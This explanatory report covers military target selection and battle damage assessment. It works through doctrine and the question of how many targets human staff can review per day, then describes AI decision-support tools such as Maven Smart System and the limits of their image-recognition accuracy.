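# Human target selection and battle damage assessment in high-tempo, automated strike campaigns

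## How are targets chosen and strikes assessed?

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, match a weapon to it, carry out the attack and judge the result. Aircraft, missiles and drones allow a large air force to hit hundreds of targets in a day, and software now helps find those targets and pass on orders. But the work before and after a strike developed around human staff, who have to establish what a building is for, whether the law allows an attack on it and, afterwards, whether the attack did what the commander wanted. If the tempo of a campaign (the number of targets struck per day) exceeds the staff's capacity for that work, they either slow the campaign or check less. Air forces faced this problem before automation, which has made it more acute.

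The US and Israeli campaign against Iran opened on 28 February 2026. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and describe hundreds more on each day of the following five weeks. They write that a counter-terrorism staff, by contrast, might plan one operation every few weeks and react to fleeting targets several times a day. They also mention a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets per day.

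*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US manual on joint targeting, describes in detail how the work is meant to be done ("joint" means that land, sea and air forces work under one commander). The Pentagon released the edition of 28 September 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. A newer edition may exist, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) limit web access to their current publications to holders of a military access card. Recent public writing, including the London paper, still quotes the 2018 text. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), Edition B, version 1. Such manuals set a standard for staffs but do not record what staffs do under pressure.

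### From first sighting to strike

The US targeting cycle has six phases, which can overlap, and NATO's is nearly the same. An invented example will show how the phases fit together. The target is a long building on the edge of an enemy garrison, where crews store missiles and load them onto launcher trucks.

In phase 1, before anyone has noticed the building, the joint force commander sets the campaign's objective, such as stopping missile attacks on a port. The commander also issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most, which ones justify dropping other work to strike at once, what actions are allowed, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. The staff choose the measures of success they will need in phase 6, such as the number of missiles launched at the port each day.

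Phase 2 is target development, which turns a suspected object into a documented target with a location, a function and a military reason to strike it. Intelligence analysts start with the whole enemy system. A missile force depends on launcher trucks, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and roads, and the analysts try to work out which of these it needs most. Then an analyst comparing satellite images sees launcher trucks backing up to the long building and opens an electronic target folder for it. To fill in the folder, the analyst assesses how soon launches would fall if the enemy lost the building, how quickly the enemy could repair it or use another, and whether there are reserves elsewhere. If the garrison keeps two months' worth of missiles in tunnels, even a perfect strike on the building may change nothing at the port for two months.

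A targeteer then continues work on the folder. Smith, in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, defines the targeteer as an expert in the full range of targeting tasks who helps to plan operations, analyse targets and prepare the material on them. The course for operational-level targeting duties at the Joint Targeting School (2026) in Virginia lasts ten training days. The folder must include aimpoints, the exact places where weapons should land, and a certified analyst measures each one in three dimensions. The loading hall would get an aimpoint, but the guardroom at the far end probably would not.

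Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, the national intelligence agencies assess whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether a building is a missile store or a vehicle depot that the army parks beside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or a possible civilian use. They reason that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave the risky cases with too little attention. The agencies' assessment does not bind the commander. NATO has removed vetting from its manual and leaves it to the member nations. In validation, a board or similar body checks that attacking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may use their weapons. In a note to the NATO text, the United States describes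 validation as a review by intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser.

The lawyer, whom US forces call the staff judge advocate, advises the commander but does not decide. Three duties matter most:

- Distinction: attack only military objectives, never civilian objects, and never civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
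- Precaution: take feasible steps to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective.

The allies have sometimes interpreted these duties differently. NATO's rule is to presume that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action if there is doubt. In a reservation to the 2021 text, the United States rejected any such legal presumption, arguing that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Department of Defense dropped that position in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Such a presumption matters little for a missile store inside a garrison, but it could determine whether a warehouse in a town may be attacked. There is a separate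 dispute about how the duties apply when strikes come fast.

Schools, hospitals, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war belong on the no-strike list, a database of places that forces may not attack. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but under the US rules the commander must have it removed from the list before anyone may authorise a strike. The store has no such protection, so once validated it joins the joint target list, which holds targets free of restrictions. A separate restricted list holds valid targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A target on either list will not necessarily be struck. The air, land and maritime commands nominate targets for a given period, the staff rank the nominations, and a cut line marks roughly how far down the ranking the available forces will reach.

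In phase 3 a weaponeer matches weapons and fuzes to the target and estimates the probability of damage from factors such as the building's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. In an invented example, if one bomb has a 0.9 chance of reaching the building and, if it gets there, a 0.7 chance of wrecking the loading hall, its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If two bombs fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.63)² ≈ 0.86. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that such estimates hold only for particular conditions and that small changes in the target can make them inaccurate.

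Trained and certified staff also make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects, for each type of weapon the weaponeer proposes. Suppose a clinic stands 200 metres from the store. A smaller bomb might lower both the estimate and the chance of wrecking the hall, so the commander has to weigh one against the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out leaving that decision to a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone. If the collateral damage concerns exceed the limits set for the theatre, the target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

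In phase 4, the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, and planners assign aircraft, munitions and tankers to the targets. They also assign satellites and drones to observe the targets after the strikes. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, demand for these has generally exceeded supply, so a shortage of evidence about the results can begin at this stage, before the strikes take place.

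In phase 5, units plan the mission in detail and fly it. Staff keep checking that the building is at the location listed in the target folder and that it still matters to the campaign. If the missiles are gone and displaced families have moved in, the attack must stop.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Everything so far describes deliberate targeting, in which forces strike targets they planned in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or that forces locate, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A launcher truck that leaves the store at dusk is a typical case. The staff may have known about the truck for months and settled how to attack it, but they did not know where or when they could strike it. Smith notes that most strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were against dynamic targets.

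US forces break the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means to confirm the truck's identity and exact position. Most of the paperwork comes in the fourth step, "target", when staff validate the truck, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, clear the airspace and obtain approval, while trying to keep a sensor on it. Commanders save time by deciding as much as possible beforehand, including what counts as a time-sensitive target, how much risk to accept and who may approve a strike. According to Tollast and colleagues, ministers and senior officials reserve decisions on the most sensitive targets for themselves, so communications have to link the defence ministry to the aircraft.

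The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept less detail on a dynamic target. A dynamic target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Someone has to judge how much is enough under time pressure. Smith writes that in the early operations in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, the compressed timelines of dynamic targeting contributed to higher civilian casualties than planners had expected.

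### Battle damage assessment

Two bombs have now hit the missile store. Battle damage assessment (BDA) is the estimate, made after a strike, of physical damage, loss of function and effect on the wider enemy system. It has three phases, one for each.

Analysts assess physical damage first. They use cockpit video, the crew's report or perhaps a single image to judge whether the weapons hit and how much damage they did. They grade damage to a building as light, moderate or severe by the share of its area affected, and they mark their confidence as confirmed, probable or possible. They also have to allow for an enemy who hides or fakes damage. The first report is due one to two hours after the information arrives.

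Loss of function takes longer to assess, and the report is due in four to six hours. Analysts usually cannot see how well a target still works, so they infer it from the physical damage, intercepted signals, human sources and other intelligence. They also estimate how long repairs will take. For both, they need to know how the target worked before the strike and which part was critical. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that analysts often have relatively little evidence. In the third phase, specialists combine the reports on individual targets into a daily assessment of the whole enemy system.

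The three answers can differ. Say an image of the store shows two holes and a third of the roof down, which the analysts grade as moderate damage. The loading crane inside still runs off a generator, and intercepted radio traffic suggests that crews loaded four trucks the following night, so the building's function has barely suffered. Yet launches against the port fall by half that week, because a different strike cut the road between the garrison and the launch sites. An analyst with only the image could not have known that the store was still working or that launches had fallen. A strike can also leave a hall's roof intact but cut its power.

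The reporting times understate the delay after a strike because they start when information is received. Cloud cover or a satellite busy elsewhere can add many hours before that point. Assessment also draws on the same staff as target selection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would ideally have the targeteer who developed a target help assess it, but in a fast campaign that targeteer is already working on the next day's targets. Commands can pass some of the work to partners outside the theatre, and NATO has a targeting centre at RAF Molesworth in England that produces target folders and conducts BDA. This divides the work among more people but does not reduce the total, and how many targets a staff of a given size can process has to be measured.

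When no image arrives, analysts may leave the entry blank or unknown, or they may enter the weaponeer's prediction as a placeholder and revise it as reports come in. For the store, the placeholder would be 0.86. When the crew confirm that both bombs reached the building, the chance of failure on the way drops out and the figure rises to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend this method because it gives the commander the best estimate available at the time, but they caution that it is less reliable for effects further removed from the weapon's direct effects. The 0.91 is also based on how such bombs generally perform against such buildings. Nobody has yet looked at this building, and its crane is still running.

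### The decision to strike again

BDA is one part of combat assessment, the sixth and last phase of the targeting cycle. Operations staff also carry out a munitions effectiveness assessment, which compares what the weapons did with what the weaponeer predicted. For the store, they might find that both bombs arrived as planned but exploded at roof level, too high to wreck the crane. The best evidence for this assessment comes from engineers and analysts who walk through the site, normally after the fighting has ended, and their work can go on for years. A collateral damage assessment covers unintended harm to people and objects that were not lawful targets. Here it might list broken windows at the clinic and no injuries reported so far.

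The reattack recommendation, which advises whether to strike the target again, draws on these assessments. The staff generally do not base it on the first physical report, although a commander may order a second attack immediately after a confirmed miss. For the missile store, BDA alone would support another strike because the building still works. The munitions assessment indicates that the same bombs with the same fuze setting would probably fail in the same way, so the weaponeer proposes a delayed fuze, which requires a new collateral damage estimate. The commander may still decline. The aim in phase 1 was to stop the attacks on the port, and launches have halved since the road was cut, so two more bombs might be more useful on the road, before the enemy repairs it, than on the store.

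## How many targets can a human staff handle in a day?

Striking the invented missile store took work by analysts, a targeteer, a weaponeer, a lawyer and a commander before the first bomb fell, and by several of them again afterwards. A large campaign repeats that work hundreds of times a day. Published figures on how many targets a staff can process come from a handful of past campaigns and measure different things.

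### What staffs managed in Libya and Iraq

NATO struggled to handle even 20 to 30 targets a day in the 2011 Libya campaign, according to *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025). Mike Hart, a retired air vice-marshal who spent more than 30 years as an intelligence officer in the Royal Air Force, does not cite a source for the figure. He blames the targeting organisation as well as a lack of aircraft. NATO had few targeteers, because each one needs formal training and accreditation. Its systems moved data too slowly, and the allies had to settle legal and policy differences. Hart recommends cloud computing and AI as the way to raise NATO's capacity more than tenfold without hiring more targeteers, but he has a commercial interest because he now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing.

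A bigger staff might not have struck many more targets in Libya. Smith writes that the coalition ran out of strategic targets within a few days. Crisis planning began only 21 days before the first strikes, and many of the planners' records on Libyan military sites were two decades old. So the figure of 20 to 30 a day may reflect a shortage of targets worth hitting as much as a shortage of people to process them.

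The figure for Iraq in 2003 is much higher. Smith reports that a dynamic targeting cell of 25 people developed over 3,000 targets in three weeks of major combat and assigned over 2,000 of them for attack. The cell therefore developed about 140 targets a day, or nearly six per person. If everyone worked a 12-hour shift, each target took about two hours of staff time on average.

The cell worked inside an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign, so the figure of two hours per target leaves out whatever the centre's other staff contributed. The US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary compiled for the air commander, puts the centre's staff at 1,966 on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. Only about 43% of them had formal training for such a centre. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003)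 describes a team at the centre that estimated collateral damage around the clock for the first two weeks, with only on-the-job training available.

The Air Force's summary also gives some reason to doubt the number of targets. Over 30 days it lists 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, meaning leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets. That is about 28 missions a day, while 2,000 assigned targets in three weeks would be about 95 targets a day. One mission can cover several targets, and the cell may have used a wider definition than the summary, but neither source explains the difference.

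Confusion over units is common in this field. The same summary lists 30,542 aimpoints that commands nominated for attack. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005) cites that number as some 30,000 targets, although one building may have several aimpoints. Aircraft and missiles struck 19,898 aimpoints, according to Air Force Magazine (2003), and 78% of those strikes supported ground forces. Much of that support took place in "kill boxes", blocks of territory in which crews look for targets themselves. This is probably why Smith describes most strikes in 2003 as dynamic although the summary lists so few dynamic missions. The other 4,306 aimpoints, which included air defences, government sites and missile forces, average about 144 a day for a headquarters of nearly 2,000 people.

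### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Planned air strikes follow a fixed timetable, the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day the aircraft fly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how that time is divided.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day starts | Length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Directive for air operations |
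| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Ranked target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Master attack plan |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Air tasking order |

Weaponeering starts 12 hours before the target list closes, so the four stages take 60 hours. The flying units have the order for the last 12 hours. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and the Air Force kept it in a 2024 manual.

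The longest stage takes 30 hours because every choice affects others. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft that can get through the air defences, and the aircraft to a qualified crew, escorts and a tanker. They often cannot give every target its best match, so they rework the assignments. Commands have done much of their coordination on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and they end up with different versions. If one command moves a target to the no-strike list while another works from an older copy, planners can send aircraft to bomb a protected place.

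The 72-hour cycle delays each strike but does not cap the number of strikes. Commands run several cycles at once, starting one day apart, according to *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets*. A force can therefore hit hundreds of targets every day even though each one takes three days to process, but the staff have more targets in progress at once. On average, the number in progress equals the number entering per day multiplied by the days each one spends in the system. At 300 a day, the staff have 900 targets in progress, and at 1,000 a day they have 3,000, any of which may change while it waits.

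The delay matters most when priorities shift, because the target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, gives a first-hand account of how this repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the US commander in the 2003 invasion. Franks had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become important. Dynamic targeting is quicker, but the paper explains that commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it, so it cannot absorb dozens of late changes. Reassigning an aircraft also upsets the plans for tankers and escorts, and more reviewers would not solve either problem.

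For a single dynamic target, the staff work can be quite fast. Newman and colleagues, who worked for the contractor SRA International, built a computer simulation of it for the US Air Force, using the service's manuals, interviews with veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq, and visits to operations centres. In the simulation, processing a nomination, working out how to attack the target, approving the attack and issuing the order took between 8 and 29 minutes, and 20 on average. General John Jumper of the US Air Force had earlier set a goal of "single digit minutes" for striking such targets. Even the fastest simulated time would leave almost none of that for an aircraft to reach the target and strike it.

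Newman and colleagues also separated the time a task waited at a desk from the time someone spent working on it. They warn that a faster tool at one desk may just move the bottleneck to the next.

### Review as a queue

Tempo, staff and checking time depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 new targets arrive for review in 24 hours and one person needs 30 minutes to check each. That is 500 staff-hours of work a day, so about 21 reviewers must be on duty at all times. With 12-hour shifts, that takes 42 people, not counting cover for days off.

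In general, a queue stays stable only if

arrival rate × review time ÷ number of staff < 1.

If 41.7 targets arrive an hour and reviews average half an hour, 21 reviewers are busy 99% of the time (41.7 × 0.5 ÷ 21 = 0.99). Targets arrive in bursts and some take longer than others, so a team with no slack falls behind and cannot catch up. Under the standard textbook assumptions about random arrivals and review times, the average target would eventually wait nearly three hours for a reviewer. With 25 reviewers, the average wait drops to about two minutes. A headquarters that staffs for the average load can therefore appear able to meet its daily total and still be hours late with urgent targets.

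If only ten reviewers are on duty, 1,000 targets a day is 2.1 times what they can handle. At 30 minutes per target, they can check 480 a day, and the other 520 join the backlog. To check all 1,000, they would have to cut each review to 14.4 minutes. Commanders can accept the backlog, shorten the reviews, or lower the tempo. Shorter reviews are harder to notice than a backlog because they leave no obvious trace in the daily figures.

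The 30-minute assumption could be too high or too low. It is longer than the 20 minutes in the simulation, but that was elapsed time with several people involved. It is much shorter than the two staff-hours per target in the 2003 cell, which had to develop its targets as well as check them. At that rate, 1,000 targets a day would take about 175 people.

The calculation also treats each target as a single task. Tollast and colleagues argue that many targets need decisions in several stages. Radio direction-finding may locate what looks like an enemy headquarters, but it is less accurate at long range and the enemy can transmit false signals. Unless the place is remote and unpopulated, the staff will want a camera or radar to confirm what is there, and other teams are competing for the same sensors. If one target in three comes back for a second half-hour review, the staff needs 28 reviewers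 instead of 21.

Reviewers are not interchangeable either, so the stability condition has to hold for each type of reviewer. A lawyer who spends five minutes on each target can review 288 in 24 hours of continuous work, so reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require four lawyers on duty around the clock. With only one on duty, adding imagery analysts cannot raise the total above 288. The cases with the highest risk to civilians may also have to wait for the Secretary of Defense, whose schedule the targeting staff does not control.

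The same arithmetic applies to damage assessment after the strikes. If a force hits 1,000 targets a day and its analysts can assess 300, the backlog grows by 700 a day. After five days it is 3,500, and the analysts would need almost 12 days to clear it even if the bombing stopped. In practice they would take the most important targets first and leave the rest. A commander who cannot wait for an assessment has to assume that the strike worked or order another one to be safe, which then needs its own assessment.

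### Prepared targets run out

The strike rate at the start of a war overstates how many targets a staff can develop in a day. The nearly 900 strikes reported in the first 12 hours against Iran in 2026 equal about 75 an hour, but Tollast and colleagues attribute the scale of the attack to decades of accumulated data. Most of the work of identifying such targets takes place in peacetime, when a difficult case can wait a week for a better image.

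Smith's history of US air campaigns illustrates how long target preparation takes. Planners began work on Bosnia in 1993 and had 444 targets by 1995, of which the joint board of NATO and the United Nations approved 87 for one planned campaign. For Iraq, planners had 4,000 potential targets by 2002. They then spent months with the intelligence agencies analysing how the Iraqi state and army worked, and held two conferences in early 2003 to review every target and aimpoint. This work produced three days' worth of targets ready to strike when the war began.

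According to Smith, in every US air campaign that has achieved its objectives since the 1991 Gulf War, air commanders noted a lack of worthwhile planned targets. This happened in both well-prepared and improvised campaigns. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, the target list grew slowly, from 250 to 976 over 78 days, an average of about nine new targets a day. Analysts had not studied the Serbian leadership and army as a system beforehand, so targeteers found it hard to explain why a given strike was necessary, and NATO was slow to approve their proposals.

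To illustrate the effect on tempo, suppose a force starts with 4,000 fully prepared targets, strikes 1,000 a day and develops 140 new ones a day, the rate of the 2003 cell. The stock shrinks by 860 a day and runs out before the end of the fifth day. From then on the force can strike only 140 new targets a day, or nine at the Kosovo rate, unless the staff spend less time on each. It can also strike the same places again, but it needs damage assessments to do so sensibly. The staff's workload is therefore heaviest after the opening days, when they have to find new targets while the first strikes still await assessment. Prepared targets also take work, because someone has to check that old records are still accurate.

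Smith leaves open whether the shortages come from too few staff or from the nature of air war, in which enemies disperse, hide and adapt. The campaign against the Islamic State suggests that understaffing is not always the cause. It began in 2014 with no validated targets, and in the first three weeks US aircraft flew 949 combat sorties but released weapons on only 100. For more than a year there was no deliberate campaign. Then Lieutenant General Charles Q. Brown Jr., who took command of the air component in June 2015, made planned targeting a priority, and within months large numbers of aircraft were bombing the group's oil business. Smith concludes that the necessary analysts had been available all along. A lack of direction from above had held the process back, and counting reviewers would not have revealed that. Even so, dynamic targets accounted for 85% of the strikes in that campaign.

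### The tempo that commanders want

Military leaders say they want far higher rates than any of these benchmarks. In a speech reported in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that US Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions in one hour. In Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026), Brigadier General Steven Carpenter says that his command must be able to "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least 1,500 targets in 24 hours. The unnamed European general whom Tollast and colleagues mention wants to identify 3,000 a day. The table applies the earlier assumptions to these rates.

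| Tempo | Targets per hour | Reviewers on duty at 30 minutes each | Minutes per target with 21 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 42 | 21 | 30 |
| 1,500 a day | 63 | 32 | 20 |
| 3,000 a day | 125 | 63 | 10 |
| 1,000 an hour | 1,000 | more than 500 | 1.3 |

The ambitions refer to different activities, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Whitworth's 1,000 decisions include both choosing and dismissing targets, and an analyst may need only seconds to dismiss a farm lorry. The European general spoke of identifying targets, which comes well before anyone approves a strike. Still, Whitworth says a cell of 20 now matches a 2003 team of 2,000, and a cell that size would have 72 seconds for each of the 1,000 decisions.

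If half an hour is enough to review a target, the table shows that 32 reviewers on duty could handle 1,500 a day, and the operations centre of 2003 had almost 2,000 people. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, Carpenter's deputy, told reporters that processing 1,500 targets a day is "beyond the human scope". His case is stronger for the work that comes before review than for review itself, because he describes headquarters receiving more sensor data than any number of people could fully process. According to Tollast and colleagues, a single Russian army in the field may present thousands of possible targets, including 170 drone crews in one recent case and at least 40 headquarters.

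Staff must also keep custody of each target, which means following it from detection to strike without losing it or confusing it with something else. If 1,500 targets a day each need tracking for an average of four hours, the staff must follow an average of 250 at a time. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Army Times that AI could spare people from tracking 600 objects by hand on one screen, while a human still makes the final decision.

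The figure of 1,500 is partly a choice. Carpenter says it is meant to secure dominance, not only to match what an enemy can do. Tollast and colleagues found a similar formula, "XX targets in XX time", in British planning slides, and they caution that such goals can crowd out judgement about what the strikes are supposed to achieve. The supply of targets is also a problem. A force striking 3,000 targets a day would have used up all 4,000 potential targets in the 2003 plan for Iraq in 32 hours. Russia would offer many more, but once the prepared targets had been struck, the staff would have to develop another 3,000 every day.

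## How does software speed up the selection of targets?

Commanders who want 1,500 or 3,000 targets a day expect software to do much of the work. A decision support system gathers data, proposes options and passes on orders, while a person is supposed to decide. The main US example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a detailed public account of it. The paper draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, so much of what is publicly known about the system comes from people who make, buy or use it.

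### From sensor to order

Suppose the staff want to find and strike the launcher truck from the earlier example.

The software first gathers data in one place. In the past, an analyst might have looked for a truck in drone video on one terminal and in radar images on another, and compared printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Maven Smart System puts the sources on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Analysts still have to judge how far to trust each source and whether its information is out of date.

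Image-recognition models then search the pictures and video and draw a yellow box around each possible target they detect. This saves analysts hours of watching screens and counting vehicles. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. The analyst still has to decide whether a box contains a missile launcher, a fuel lorry or a decoy. If nobody looks at the pictures without boxes, a launcher that the model misses there will go unnoticed.

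Next, the software groups reports about the same place. A radar image, a drone video and an intercepted call may all point to one crossroads within ten minutes. The software shows them together on the map, so nobody has to compare coordinates and times by hand. Someone still has to judge whether all three concern the same truck and whether they are independent, because two reports that come from one informant do not confirm each other.

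The truck then needs approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a digital workflow that runs from intelligence analysts to the officers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to the analysts who examine the damage. A shared record reduces emailing and makes it less likely that one command will work from an old list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that several senior headquarters now brief directly from the system instead of making slides. The lawyer may find the relevant information faster, but still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

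The software proposes a weapon by ranking the available aircraft and launchers. In public demonstrations, a user clicks on a target and compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which reduces the need to call the units. The ranking does not show which fuze to use, or whether a smaller bomb would spare a nearby clinic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that these systems can reliably match weapons to targets and would leave the matching to experienced staff.

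Once a person approves the strike, Maven can send the target data and the order straight to the Army's artillery control system, which avoids the delay and errors of retyping coordinates. The commander still decides whether to fire, and someone must still check that the target has not moved close to civilians, such as a truck that has since parked beside a block of flats.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes him giving a looser count: "six, eight, ten". Vice Admiral Whitworth said at a conference covered by Breaking Defense in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. The trade publication C4ISRNET reported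 in 2024 that soldiers could pass on a target in under a minute, but that figure covers only the handover, not the earlier step of deciding that the object is a target.

Ukraine has a comparable pair of systems. Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield, and Avengers recognises military vehicles in drone video. In the US arrangement, too, the image models are separate from the map and also feed other tools. This design lets developers replace a poor model without making every user learn a new system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems differ substantially, but all help staff gather and sort intelligence, usually for targeting.

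### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts the early years. The team had image models working in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special forces there found them useless and disconnected them. The models later proved more helpful. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir's platform for displaying the video and the detections became Maven Smart System.

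The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, was the first to use Maven for targeting, starting in 2020. The first trial went badly. The corps and its contractors then worked in 90-day cycles in which engineers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and both decided what to fix next. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed them to the Ukrainians as "points of interest". According to Kraus, the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

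Since then the number of users has risen quickly, but published counts disagree. In May 2025 Whitworth spoke of 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. That implies fewer than 5,000 in March 2024, yet Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress that year that Maven had "tens of thousands". Whitworth's count covered users of the image models that his organisation, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), supplies to more than 35 tools, whereas CSIS gives the same number for Maven Smart System alone. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations around the world, had licences for the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000. These figures show how widely the military has adopted the system,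 but not how many people use it to select targets, because a user may be a targeteer or an officer preparing a briefing.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's AI office to take over oversight of Maven from NGA within 30 days. Since 2022, NGA, which specialises in imagery, had produced Maven's image models, while the AI office, whose job is to spread AI across the armed forces, had paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed its text functions. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Maven was to become a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it stable, long-term funding. The Army would handle future contracts with Palantir.

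### What language models add

Large language models can answer written questions about the objects that image models find. An officer might ask which launcher trucks stopped at the same fuel depot this week, instead of searching through days of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Someone then has to judge whether a pattern reflects a plan or is a coincidence. The language models also help staff search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

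GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official in her book for a fivefold gain in speed. Neither account defines processing a target. If processing includes a half-hour human review, 5,000 targets a day would require 105 reviewers on duty around the clock. The figure is more plausible as the rate at which software can produce candidate targets than as the rate at which people can approve them.

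Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, warns about the limits of general-purpose language models in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He gives the example of the word "destroy", which to a targeteer means that the target cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission, so a plan to destroy something has to account for repairs as well as damage. He argues that a model needs training on military terms and data about munitions to interpret the word correctly. Newer models may define the word correctly, but they would still need information about how a particular building works and what the available bombs would do to it.

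Relying on a language model also means relying on its supplier. Maven used Anthropic's Claude, the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, conceded that the department had depended on a single vendor and could not easily switch, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

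### How often the image models are right

Two accounts of Maven's first months seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building one week into combat trials in the Middle East. But Kraus writes that more than half of the detections were wrong in the early deployment to Somalia.

Accuracy figures for target-recognition software can differ because they may measure different things, such as the share of targets found or the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a day's images show 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A model finds 80 of the launchers (80%) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms. Of its 179 flags, 55% are therefore wrong. This percentage rises as targets become rarer. With only ten launchers among the 10,000 vehicles,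 the same model would raise about 100 false alarms for every eight launchers it found. Staff therefore cannot tell from a single "accuracy" figure how much checking they will have to do.

The models also worked less well in places that did not resemble their training images. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against the jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so adapting to a new country could take a lot of human work before the software saved any. Probasco found that soldiers sometimes switched an algorithm off when they noticed its accuracy falling, a sensible precaution that depends on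 someone checking often enough.

These problems date from Maven's earlier years, and CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024. NGA's disclosures about accuracy are less specific than the old figures. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven's models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no rates. To assess this claim, an outsider would need to know how many targets the models and the analysts each missed, and how many false alarms each raised, when given the same images. NGA has launched a pilot programme to accredit image models, which could produce such figures.

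### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?
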